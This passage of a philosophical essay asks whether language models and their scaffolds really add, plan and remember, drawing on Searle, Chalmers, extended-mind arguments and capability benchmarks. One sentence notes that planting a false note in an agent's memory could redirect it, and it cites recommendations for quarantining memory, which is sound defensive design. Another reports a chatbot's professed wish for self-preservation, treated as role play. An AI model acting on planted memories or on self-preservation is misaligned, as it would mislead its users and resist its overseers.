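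Millière and Rathkopf call the stronger demand "mechanistic chauvinism". They say the chauvinist assumes that a language model's method can't be general if it differs from the human one, however well the model performs. Their counterexample is a model that has learned a general procedure for adding, different from the one people use. It would be competent at addition and might well be better at it than people. They think some linguists make the same mistake about grammar when they dismiss language models as statistical predictors of the next word. Studies of the models' internals suggest that the models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, though perhaps not by the computations that formal linguistics describes.

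Block had also rejected this kind of chauvinism. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different engineering principles from ours. He wrote that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument excludes only one way of producing sensible replies.

Chauvinism is one of two anthropocentric biases that Millière and Rathkopf describe. The other is overlooking what they call auxiliary factors, which can make a model fail a test of an ability it has, as the explicit questions about grammar did in Hu and Frank's experiment. Such demands can also make a comparison with people unfair. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions,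 practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did at least as well as people, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

A model may also lack enough computation to finish a task. Millière and Rathkopf tested a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In their example, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what that was. With the same weights, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

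Auxiliary factors could be used to excuse any failure. To guard against this, Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the failure was caused by the parts of the system that account for its successes. If something else caused it, the failure is little evidence about whether the system has the ability. This test can be hard to apply. In one dispute, models that could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" did worse when the experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues attributed this to poor counting rather than a poor grasp of analogy. But anyone solving the shuffled puzzles has to keep track of positions in the new alphabet, so it isn't obvious that counting is a separate skill, and behavioural results alone may not settle whether it is.

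One objection is that human cognition is the natural standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and language models learned from what people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start with human cognition. They want it to guide the search without setting the conditions for success, and they expect the list of capabilities to change as researchers learn how the models work.

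### Three different requirements

"The right kind of mechanism" can therefore mean the human mechanism, some general mechanism, or anything other than looking up whole answers. The adders show that a system can meet one of these requirements without meeting another. The table includes a binary adder, which converts the numbers to ones and zeros and adds them as a computer chip does. The three-digit adder is assumed to have separate instructions for each column.

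| System | Does more than look up whole answers | Has a general method | Uses a schoolchild's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table adder | No | No | No |
| Three-digit adder | Yes | No | Yes, for three columns |
| Binary adder | Yes | Yes | No |
| General adder | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Which requirement is reasonable depends on what someone wants to know. A psychologist who wants to use a model to explain people needs one that has the human mechanism, or something close to it. For someone who wants to know whether a system can add, a general method is the better requirement, because there is no good reason to exclude the binary adder.

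Excluding lookup is the weakest of the three requirements, and it needs careful wording because schoolchildren also use lookup when they add. They remember, for example, that 6 and 9 make 15. There are 100 single-digit sums to remember, and with a rule for carrying, these are enough to add numbers of any length. The table adder needs 8,100 entries for two-digit numbers alone. The objection to it must therefore be that every new sum needs a new entry, not that it stores answers.

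Da Pelo and colleagues also suggest a requirement that isn't specifically human, a "minimal cognitive core" that any cognitive system needs. It combines perception, internal states that respond to feedback and context, and actions that affect what the system perceives next. Apes would probably meet this requirement, but none of the adders would, since none perceives or acts on its surroundings. The requirement may be reasonable for cognition in general, but someone who applied it to arithmetic would have to explain why adding depends on perception.

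Millière and Rathkopf prefer to require a general mechanism, but their reason doesn't fully support the view that mechanism matters in itself. In an earlier version of their paper, they say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't deal with new cases. Someone who thinks only behaviour matters could give the same reason, since failing on new cases is a failure of behaviour. Block's machine has no new cases to fail on, because its tapes cover everything anyone could type in an hour. Anyone who denies that it thinks has to hold that the mechanism matters even when it makes no difference to any answer. For systems that could actually exist, whose stored answers can't cover every case, it's enough to treat the mechanism as evidence of how the system would handle new cases.

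## The view that simulating some capabilities amounts to having them

If a capability requires the right kind of mechanism, a computer that simulates the mechanism might have the capability, or it might only model it, as weather software models the weather. Defenders of a third view say the answer depends on the capability. They argue that a computer simulating addition is actually adding, even though a computer simulating rain doesn't produce rain.

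People use "simulation" to mean three different things. A process simulation reproduces the causal steps of the original, as the general adder does and a neuron-by-neuron computer model of a brain would. An output imitation reproduces only the results. The table adder is an output imitation, and Centaur may be no more than one. In role play, a language model writes the words of a character who has the capability. For example, a model continuing a story about a ship's navigator may write out the navigator's route.

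### Searle's storm

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to using computers to test theories of the mind.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. He knows no Chinese, but the instructions are so good that his written answers to questions about a story read like a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running those instructions would do, but he understands none of the story. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

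Searle thought the idea that a computer simulation of understanding understands anything should have seemed suspicious from the start. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, or simulated lactation to produce milk.

Searle meant this to count against simulations of a process as well as imitations of its output. Some critics asked him to suppose that the program simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied by imagining, instead of a computer, a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they copy the formal structure of the firings without the brain's causal power to produce intentionality, the property of being about something. He allowed that a brain made of other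 materials might have this power, and said we could learn only from experience which materials would work.

The usual reply is that some simulations produce the real thing. A simulated storm produces numbers that describe water, but a simulation of a child adding 36 and 59 produces the actual sum, 95. Searle partly conceded this by accepting that a machine can calculate without understanding numbers. He wrote that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and that a computer which answers 4 to "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means 4. The comparison with storms therefore doesn't settle whether a system that simulates planning or remembering really does it, because these might resemble calculation more than rain.

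### Chalmers's criterion

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) proposed a way to tell the two kinds of case apart. He began with what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation.

The general adder's routine needs two internal states, "no carry" and "carry 1". At each column, the current state and the two digits determine which digit to write and which state comes next:

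(no carry; 6 and 9) → (carry 1; write 5)

(carry 1; 3 and 5) → (no carry; write 9)

There are 100 possible pairs of digits and two states, so the full routine has 200 such rules. On Chalmers's definition, a device implements the routine if someone can match the device's physical states, inputs and outputs with those in the rules so that every rule holds. A rule holds if, whenever the device's state and input correspond to the rule's left side, the device reliably goes into the state and produces the output that correspond to its right side. The device could be made of silicon, gears or water pipes.

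Searle argued that under some interpretation even his wall runs a word processor. Chalmers answered that the wall would have to respond correctly to every input it might have received, so labelling a series of its states after they have occurred isn't enough. For a computation with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, there are at least 10^1000 separate requirements, and hardly any physical system would meet them all.

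Chalmers called the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology. A property is an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern, such as moving the system, stretching it, or replacing each small part with another that does the same job. Process simulations preserve the pattern, so they have all the organisational invariants of the original system but only model its other properties.

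Digestion isn't an organisational invariant. If a surgeon gradually replaced the parts of a gut with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, the gut would at some point stop breaking down food and releasing energy. Being a hurricane isn't an organisational invariant either, because it requires wind and air. Searle was therefore right that simulating a storm doesn't produce one, and Chalmers can agree.

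Chalmers didn't discuss addition or planning, but his criterion is easy to apply to both. Addition by carrying meets it, because the 200 rules concern only states and digits. Planning meets it if planning consists in representing a goal, working out what different actions would lead to, and choosing among them, since neurons and silicon could both do these things. Carrying out the plan may not meet it, because a simulated cook who plans a dinner can't feed anyone.

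Memory is a mixed case. Storing information and using it later depends only on the causal pattern. But Chalmers made an exception for properties that depend partly on a system's surroundings, such as knowledge, because nobody can know something that isn't true. Remembering a wedding seems similar, because a perfect copy of a guest's brain, made the day after, would have the same recollections without having been at the wedding.

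Chalmers argued that mental capabilities depend only on causal pattern. For states such as belief and learning, he relied on the theory, associated with David Armstrong and David Lewis, that a state is a belief because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Searle rejected this because he thought that a belief consists in having a certain content, which no formal role supplies. Chalmers replied that although a program is only a set of symbols, a running program is a physical system in which voltages affect one another much as neurons do. He thought that the understanding in Searle's Chinese room belongs to the whole system, including the instructions and the slips of paper. Searle answered that the man in the room could memorise everything and still not understand Chinese. Chalmers responded that the man's skull would then contain two systems, only one of which understood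 Chinese.

Neither side has an argument about understanding that the other has to accept. Searle's room is less persuasive about arithmetic. Suppose the instructions set out the carrying routine for Chinese numerals. The man doesn't know that he is adding, but he produces the right sum for any two numbers. If Searle's adding machine can calculate, so can the room.

Chalmers's criterion doesn't support the claim that imitating a system's outputs amounts to having its capabilities. He accepted that giant lookup tables like Block's might have no mental life, and that two systems with different minds could behave alike. The table adder has no state that corresponds to carrying 1, so it doesn't implement the carrying routine. An imitation might happen to share the original's causal pattern, but matching outputs wouldn't be enough to show that it does.

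The criterion is also incomplete, because a system has causal patterns at many levels of detail. If addition is only the pattern that leads from two numbers to their sum, the table adder has it for two-digit numbers, but if addition requires a schoolchild's routine, even the binary adder lacks it. Requiring every detail of the human process leads to what Da Pelo and colleagues call the Wiener paradox, after the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Chalmers asked for a level fine enough to determine what causes the behaviour, which for a brain is probably the level of neurons or something coarser. His criterion explains why simulating the right mechanism would be enough, but it doesn't identify that mechanism.

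### Characters and the models that write them

Language models raise a further problem because they can write convincingly about abilities and experiences they may not have. When asked about its anxieties, one GPT model wrote that the thought of public speaking made its heart race and its palms sweat, although it has no body.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say what the character believes or wants without attributing human characteristics to the model. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, compare this to saying that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, which doesn't imply that the actor made the same mistake. As they describe the proposal, the model starts with a range of possible characters that narrows with each token, much as a role takes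 shape in improvised theatre.

Some of a character's states may be more of a pretence than others. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, suggests that in some narrow settings little distinguishes role-played beliefs from real ones. A chatbot's professed desire for self-preservation is still "mere" role play, though it might come closer to a real desire if the chatbot had a longer lifetime and a persistent memory.

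Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the chatbot as a "quasi-agent". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and Chalmers leaves open whether it has real beliefs too. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap", since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has them. Similarly, a system would have quasi-planning whenever its behaviour looked enough like planning, which is close to the view that reliable behaviour is sufficient for having a capability.

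Chalmers also attributes these states to a particular thing, a thread, which is a series of running copies of the model in which each copy receives the conversation so far from the one before. Different computers may therefore produce successive replies in one conversation. If a character announces a plan in one reply and carries it out in the next, the plan may have passed between the two replies only as text.

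Congdon objects that a single prompt to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, so they look more like predictions about a particular context than a psychological state. Abilities are harder to change this way. A prompt can make a model claim to be a great mathematician, but it can only help the model solve problems that were already within its ability.

In a debate on Twitter, Chalmers wrote that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, asked whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a dialogue also realises Kennedy. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a forum post about the exchange, suggests that the two roles differ because a Kennedy character can't sign a cheque or telephone Jacqueline, while an assistant character has actual users and gets a result when it runs code. On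 this reasoning, a character's abilities are more real than its biography, because other people can use what it produces.

### Could a character plan if nothing else did?

A character can be worse at something than the model that writes it. A model that can add might give 85 as the sum of 36 and 59 while playing a child who forgets to carry. But a character can't be reliably better than the model without help, just as an actor who can't play the violin needs someone else to supply the music when portraying a violinist. So if a character keeps giving correct answers to sums that no one has listed the answers to, either the model or a tool must be working them out.

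Planning is less straightforward. In a novel, a plan can succeed because the author decides that it will. But suppose a model plays a navigator who has to find a real route through ten junctions, each with four exits, and only one sequence of exits works. Random guessing would succeed about once in a million attempts (4^10 is 1,048,576), so a navigator who regularly succeeds isn't guessing at random. The model may have copied the route from its training data, in which case someone else probably did the planning. Search software in the scaffold may have found it. Or the model may have compared possible routes itself.

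A person can get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall, without comparing routes or thinking ahead. A model that had learned this rule could apply it to a maze described in its context and write out the route as the navigator's plan. The route would be correct, but if planning means comparing the likely results of different actions, the model would have produced it without any planning. Asking for the shortest route would reveal the rule's limits, because following the wall leads into dead ends. A correct plan for a new problem is therefore evidence that some process used information about that problem, but not that the process was planning.

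Even if something did plan, it may not have been the character. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) discuss a Dungeons & Dragons game in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Attributing beliefs and desires to the Queen helps to predict the game. But Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind, because a simpler and more robust explanation refers only to the players' minds. On that explanation, Roberta planned any successful ambush by the Queen.

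They think chatbot characters may be different. Following Dennett, they argue that it is at least plausible that such a character has beliefs and intentions of its own, since nobody could predict the conversation efficiently without attributing them to it. On their account, the character's mind emerges from the exchange between user and model and isn't located inside the model. They don't try to show that Dennett's theory of mental states is true. Someone who thinks planning requires a mechanism would treat a model that compares routes the way the paper treats Roberta, and credit the plan to the model. If the model only followed the wall, the same person would say that nothing planned, even if the easiest way to predict the navigator's behaviour were to assume that he planned.

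### Lerchner's argument about consciousness

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea that the right causal pattern is enough for consciousness. He argues that computation can simulate consciousness but never instantiate it (bring it into existence). The voltages in a chip, for example, vary continuously and count as zeros and ones only under some scheme for dividing them up. In Lerchner's view, such a scheme requires a "mapmaker", a thinking being who already has experiences, so computation is a description that depends on experience and can't produce it. He doesn't claim that only living things can be conscious, but says that if a machine were conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution and not its program.

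Chalmers's account of implementation provides a partial reply. People choose how to label a device's states, but whether it then obeys all 200 rules for adding depends on the device. He conceded that any complex system implements many computations at once and that none of them is the uniquely correct description. He argued separately that consciousness is an organisational invariant. Suppose a surgeon installs a silicon copy of one of your brain circuits, with a switch between the two. If silicon produced a different experience, flipping the switch might change the red you see to blue, yet you would never notice, because your thoughts and reactions would stay the same. Chalmers found this absurd, though someone who thinks experience can change independently of thoughts and reactions may accept it.

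Lerchner's target is consciousness, so his conclusion extends to adding, planning or remembering only with a further premise, such as that a system must feel something to do these things. Harnad (2012) accepts such a premise in *The causal topography of cognition*, a reply to Chalmers. He treats cognition as felt, and argues that a computer can simulate its causal structure but not implement it. The premise is hard to believe about arithmetic, since hardly anyone thinks a calculator must feel something to add. Even if Lerchner is right that computation depends on a mapmaker, that would matter little to a calculator's users, because they could supply the interpretation themselves and the sums would still be correct.

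## The view that external tools and memory can belong to the system that has the capability

Defenders of extended cognition argue that a tool closely enough involved in someone's thinking is part of the system that thinks. When a person or a model uses a calculator this way, the adding may belong to the system that includes both, although it seems natural to say that the calculator did it for them. Testing the person without the calculator would then be like testing a brain with a piece missing.

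### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, began with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Imagining a quarter turn takes a player about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning the shape on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the button does. They thought the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking, and saw no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

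Their general rule, known as the parity principle, is that when a part of the world does something we would readily call part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the process.

Clark and Chalmers applied the same reasoning to memory. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They also imagined Twin Otto, whose brain and body are exactly like Otto's but whose notebook says 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so on their view he and Otto have different beliefs even though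 their brains are identical.

Clark and Chalmers rejected the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because we could equally say that Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. In their view, both descriptions add an unnecessary step, since Otto uses his notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory. They accepted that people may not ordinarily use the word "belief" this way, but thought people should, because it would make explanations simpler. They did not extend the argument to consciousness, which they said might depend on the brain alone.

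They listed four features that make the notebook a good case:

- **Constancy:** Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- **Access:** He can get the information without difficulty.
- **Trust:** He automatically accepts what it says.
- **Past endorsement:** The information is there because he consciously accepted it at some point.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief, since people may acquire beliefs without noticing. Clark's *Memento's Revenge* lists only the other three conditions. By those conditions, he wrote, a book in his home library would not count as part of his mind, and neither would mobile access to Google, because it fails the condition that the information be trusted.

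### A notes file, a search tool and a route solver

Suppose a language model plans deliveries for a bakery. It can save notes in a file, search the web, and call a route solver, a program an engineer wrote to find the shortest route through a list of stops.

| Condition | Notes file | Web search | Route solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Yes, if the scaffold always loads it | No, if the model often answers without searching | Yes, if the model calls it for every route |
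| Access | Yes, while the file is short | Partly, since the model must find the right page | Yes, once the model has listed the stops |
| Trust | Yes, if only reliable information gets in | No, since web pages may be wrong | Yes |
| Past endorsement | Roughly, if the model wrote the notes | No | No |

The notes file is the part most like Otto's notebook. If two copies of the model have files that give different closing days for the same café, they will plan different routes even though their weights are the same, much as Otto and Twin Otto walk to different streets. But how well the comparison holds depends on the scaffold. If the scaffold leaves opening the file to the model, and the model often doesn't open it, the file doesn't meet the constancy condition. If the file grows too long for the context, other software has to select a few notes, and the rest can't influence the plan.

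How far an agent's memory can be trusted also depends on its design. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that only approved processes write to long-term memory, and that anything from users stay in quarantine until it has been checked. It also recommends labelling memories "gold", "silver" or "untrusted", and keeping the model's working notes separate so that guesses aren't stored as knowledge. These precautions make it more reasonable for a model to rely on its notes as Otto relies on his notebook. Without them, anyone who could plant a false note could redirect the van. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe a false entry someone else had put in his notebook, but gave no definite answer.

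The four conditions are less suitable for the route solver, because Clark and Chalmers wrote them for stored beliefs. The solver is more like the Tetris button, so the parity principle applies to it directly. Eight stops can be visited in 40,320 orders. If a network compared these orders internally, most people would call the comparison part of its planning, so by the parity principle the solver's comparison is part of planning too. On this view, the model and the solver plan the route together. The principle doesn't imply that the model could plan it alone, or that the model inside the calculator adder can add.

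### Objections from Adams and Aizawa

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that something is part of a cognitive process because it interacts closely with one. Nerve cells make a muscle contract, for example, but they are not part of the muscle. They also argue that if reliable availability, frequent use and trust were enough, a rock that someone always carried and trusted would be part of that person's memory.

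*"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), a blog post, quotes Clark's reply that it makes almost no sense to ask whether a pencil is "cognitive" by itself, because it makes no sense to ask this about a neuron. This answers the joke, since a neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 but can belong to a system that does. It doesn't explain why the pencil belongs to the system. To explain why an object belongs, Clark and Chalmers rely on the role of the contents of Otto's notebook, which guide his actions as Inga's memories guide hers. An ordinary rock doesn't have this role, however much its owner trusts it, because it stores no addresses.

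Adams and Aizawa think having the right role is not enough. They say a theory of extended minds needs a "mark of the cognitive", a way to distinguish cognitive processes from others, though they concede that psychology has no well-established account of it. They propose that a cognitive process must involve states whose meaning doesn't come from social convention, unlike the ink in Otto's notebook, which gives an address only because people have agreed on what the letters mean. They also propose that it must be the right kind of causal process, and they think that, on the evidence so far, such processes occur only in the brain.

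Clark answered the point about meaning by imagining Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later. We would surely count the pictures as part of a Martian's memory, even though the words get their meaning from convention. He thought it was enough that the notebook is connected to a brain whose states have meaning of their own. Requiring cognitive states to have their own meaning also does little to separate a language model from its notes. If a model's internal states have meaning only because people gave the words meaning, neither the model nor its notes are cognitive by this test.

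Adams and Aizawa argue that remembering and using a notebook are different kinds of process, because human memory has regularities that notebooks don't share. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best. Clark replied that processes inside the brain may differ from one another just as much, and that a more general theory of storing and retrieving information might cover them all. Which of them is right depends partly on whether the question is about how human memory works or about whether a system can retain information. Otto's notebook is a poor model of human memory, just as Centaur may be a poor model of human choice, but it would be chauvinistic to conclude from this that Otto and his notebook can't retain an address.

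### Rupert's alternative

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts that thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings, but argues that this supports only "embedded" cognition, in which a mind that stays inside the organism uses things outside it. By analogy, we can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. Rupert thinks we should prefer the embedded account if it explains the same facts, because it requires less change to existing theory.

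He also raises a dilemma about directory enquiries. Otto can always ring the service, easily gets any number he wants, and believes whatever the operator tells him. By the conditions of constancy, access and trust, Otto already has a true belief about the number of everyone listed, which is absurd. Requiring past endorsement would avoid this result, since Otto has never thought about most of those numbers. But it would make the notebook's status depend on what once happened in Otto's mind, and so bring back the boundary between person and surroundings that Clark and Chalmers wanted to remove.

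A defender can reply that the embedded account makes explanations more complicated, because they must include the notebook every time Otto uses it. Clark and Chalmers also allow for borderline cases, in which there may be no definite answer. Neither reply fully resolves the dilemma, but the dilemma is about belief and is less troubling for capabilities. We can naturally say that the bakery's agent can supply any of a million addresses because it can search a customer database, though it would be odd to say that it believes them all.

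*Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* describes the argument between the two camps as a stalemate, and mentions a 2012 proposal by Kaplan to settle it with a theory of what makes something a component of a mechanism. Someone can test the bakery's agent before the argument is settled. Both camps can agree that the model finds the shortest route with the solver and may not find it alone, even though they disagree about whether to call the solver part of the thinker or a tool. A test report that specifies exactly what was switched on would be useful to both.

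### Capabilities outside the weights

AI engineers now use a practical version of this idea. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, the April 2026 review mentioned in the introduction, takes from Clark and Chalmers the idea that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance, but sets aside their stronger claim about what minds are.

The review describes three things that developers move out of the model. Memory stores information between sessions, because the context is limited and a model alone carries over little or nothing. Skills are reusable instructions for a task, because a model that works out a long procedure from scratch each time does it inconsistently. Protocols are fixed formats for communicating with tools, services and other agents, because free-form requests often go wrong. The scaffold runs all three and has to balance them, since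 loading more memories leaves less room in the context for skills.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a feature to a large program, test it and submit the change. Without external support, the model has to keep the program's structure, the team's conventions and the state of the work in one fragile prompt. A model with the same weights could instead use stored notes that describe the project, skill files that set out the conventions, and protocols that keep its tool requests in the right form, while a scaffold checks the results.

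*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (Zhao, 2026) cites a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed 22.0 per cent of 84 tasks without skill files and 45.3 per cent with them. This is good evidence that what an agent can do depends on more than its weights. But it doesn't favour extended cognition over Rupert's view, because a mind located entirely inside the agent would also do better with good instructions.

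Zhao sets a stricter standard for when an AI system becomes part of its user's mind. The user and the system must adapt to each other over a sustained period (Zhao suggests at least six months). The system must also do the job about as well as the user would, including in new situations, and its actions and the user's life must affect each other. A spell-checker doesn't become part of its user on this account, even though people adapt to it. If we apply the standard to an agent's own tools, a fixed skill file fails because it never changes in response to the model. A notes file that the model keeps revising comes closer, although a model with fixed weights can adapt to the file only by reading it.

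### The charge of contortion

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, argues sharply against this view. It calls the workarounds mentioned in the introduction "capability contortions" and objects that they hide a system's weaknesses. Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. According to the paper, retrieval hides both the model's imprecise recall and its lack of a lasting memory of its own experiences that it can update.

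The paper's test of long-term memory is designed to rule out such workarounds. The tester presents the information in one session and asks about it in another, with external tools such as internet search disabled. In between, the system must go through 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. It might then have to:

- give the hobby of a fictional person it was told about,
- repeat a phone number or a limerick exactly,
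- explain the plot of a 3,000-word story,
- match a voice or a face to a name, or
- use a person's new weight, without a reminder, when calculating their body mass index.

These tests account for 10 of the 100 points in the paper's overall score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on them, though GPT-5 scored 57 overall.

A defender of extended systems can object that disabling external tools assumes from the start that they aren't part of the system. Otto would fail a memory test without his notebook, but the result would tell us little about how he manages at home. A defender of the test could reply that psychologists also test people's memory without notebooks, and that the test is meant to measure the same abilities in machines. Disabling the tools is fair for comparing models with people, but it doesn't show that a model with a notes file can't remember.

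The paper suggests that real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights in response to experience. A defender could ask why an added module counts as memory when an added file does not. One possible answer is that changes to the weights can affect everything the model does, while a file has no effect until the model reads it. This difference might matter a great deal for learning to recognise a voice, which is hard to describe in writing, and very little for remembering a phone number.

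The fairest way to test this difference is to repeat the same tests with the notes file switched on. If the system still fails to recognise voices, or forgets to apply the new weight unless someone reminds it, the file is a poor substitute for memory, wherever it is stored. If the system passes every test after a week of other work, the objection that the file hides a weakness in the whole system is much weaker. The model alone would still have no long-term memory, and anyone planning to use it without the file would need to know that.

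### Three roles for an external resource

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, distinguishes three roles for an external resource. It can supply a finished result, preserve something the model produced, or carry out part of the inference. Switching the resource on and off doesn't show what it contributes.

A map is an example of a finished result. Wu imagines two systems that have the same accurate map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both can find routes that the mapmaker never considered. They then receive reports on all 15 possible connections between the six places in a new environment. One system makes a new map from the reports, while the other keeps the old one. No question about the old map, however difficult, would have revealed this difference. A system that uses someone else's map therefore deserves credit for finding routes, but its success is not evidence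 that it can make maps.

The bakery's notes file can have the role of preserving a conclusion that the model has drawn. Suppose that on Monday the model compares reports of ten failed deliveries, works out that a café accepts nothing before nine o'clock, and writes this down. On Tuesday it starts a new session with an empty context, reads the note, and plans a later stop at the café. Wu treats retaining information across an interruption as a separate achievement from acquiring it, and does not regard externally stored information as less genuinely retained.

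The route solver does part of the inference, since it compares possible orders after the model lists the stops. Wu discusses a less clear-cut case, a method for solving puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few inputs with their outputs, and the task is to produce the output for a new input. A model helps generate candidate programs, and other software runs them on the examples to see which fit. Wu credits the whole system with finding the rule, because its success doesn't show how much the model could have done alone.

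Removing the map, the notes or the solver could make an agent fail in each of these cases, so an evaluator can't tell from the failure alone which role the resource had. Without its file on Tuesday, the bakery's agent might send the van to the café at eight. But the file only stored a conclusion that the model had reached from ten delivery reports, and the model might well reach it again from the same reports. If the bakery's manager had written the note instead, removing it would cause the same mistake, even if the model could never have worked out the opening time. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to find out who wrote the note and whether the model can work out the opening time from the reports.

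The same caution applies to Clark and Chalmers's argument for extended minds, which points out that removing the external part of a coupled system reduces its competence, just as removing part of a brain would. Cutting off an agent's electricity also reduces its competence, but we don't consider the power station part of the system that plans the agent's route.

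## The view that a capability should be credited part by part

On the fifth view, neither yes nor no is a good answer to whether the bakery's agent can plan deliveries. The agent might find the shortest route whenever it has the solver, remember opening times only while its notes file is loaded, and never learn from drivers' reports that a street has become one-way. Defenders of this view would record these findings separately, because a single verdict would hide some of them.

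In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review a dispute over whether language models have a theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe. Psychologists test this ability with stories such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A person who has read only the label will believe that the bag contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, failed to infer that the person would now know about the popcorn. He concluded that such models probably lack a theory of mind. But Pi and colleagues found that many errors of this kind came from a failure to infer that people can see into a transparent bag. When the story stated this, many of the errors disappeared. The models seem to have been better at tracking beliefs than at working out what someone could see, a difference that a single verdict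 on theory of mind can hide.

### What a claim should specify

Wu argues that a claim about a capability should specify the system, the time, the family of tasks, the inputs and the resources. "The agent can learn opening times" might become "this month, the model with its notes file can learn the opening times of cafés from ten delivery reports, without searching the web". The longer claim is easier to test, and its meaning is less likely to change during an argument.

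The bearer and the time matter especially for learning. A language model learns a great deal in training, but the learner is the model together with a training procedure. After developers fix the weights and remove the procedure, the remaining system is a different bearer, which may learn much less or in other ways. The fact that a system once acquired a map therefore doesn't show that it can acquire maps now.

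### Map users and mapmakers

Two systems from the previous section, the mapmaker and the map user, hold the same map of six places. When given reports on the passages in a new environment, the mapmaker makes a new map, while the map user keeps the old one. Wu uses them to show how far credit for a capability can extend.

Six places form 15 pairs, and each pair either has a passage joining it or doesn't, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible maps. Both systems store their map as a grid of ones and zeros and use the same method to find routes. From the starting place, they list every place one step away, then every new place one step from those, and so on, noting how they reached each place. Because the method finds nearer places before farther ones, the first route it finds to a place is always a shortest one.

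An observer who knows this can credit both systems with finding every route on this map, including those nobody has tested, provided the map is accurate and the program runs as described. The credit doesn't cover journeys whose length varies with the traffic, because the method only counts steps.

For each pair of places, a tester can ask whether a passage joins them, whether any route does, and which route is shortest. The two systems give the same answers to all 45 questions, so the tester can't tell from the answers which one is the mapmaker.

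Wu's Proposition 1 generalises the case to any finite collection of two or more targets, such as maps, that meets two conditions: any two targets must differ in the answer to at least one question, and each must have a set of reports that fits it alone. According to the proposition, two systems can then have the same representation of one target and answer every question about it correctly, although only one of them can acquire the other targets from reports. A corollary is that no series of questions about the original target, however long, can distinguish the two systems.

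The proof constructs the two systems with the same stored map and route-finding method. The first ignores all reports, and the second has a procedure that matches each set of reports to its target and stores the result. Before any reports arrive, both systems give the same answers, because every answer depends only on the map and the method. After reports about a new target arrive, the first system still uses its old map. At least one question has a different answer on the new map, and the first system gets it wrong.

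Wu acknowledges that this is elementary mathematics, but it means that success on hundreds of difficult routes doesn't justify saying that a system "understands maps" and then expecting it to map a new town.

### Being told a rule and finding it

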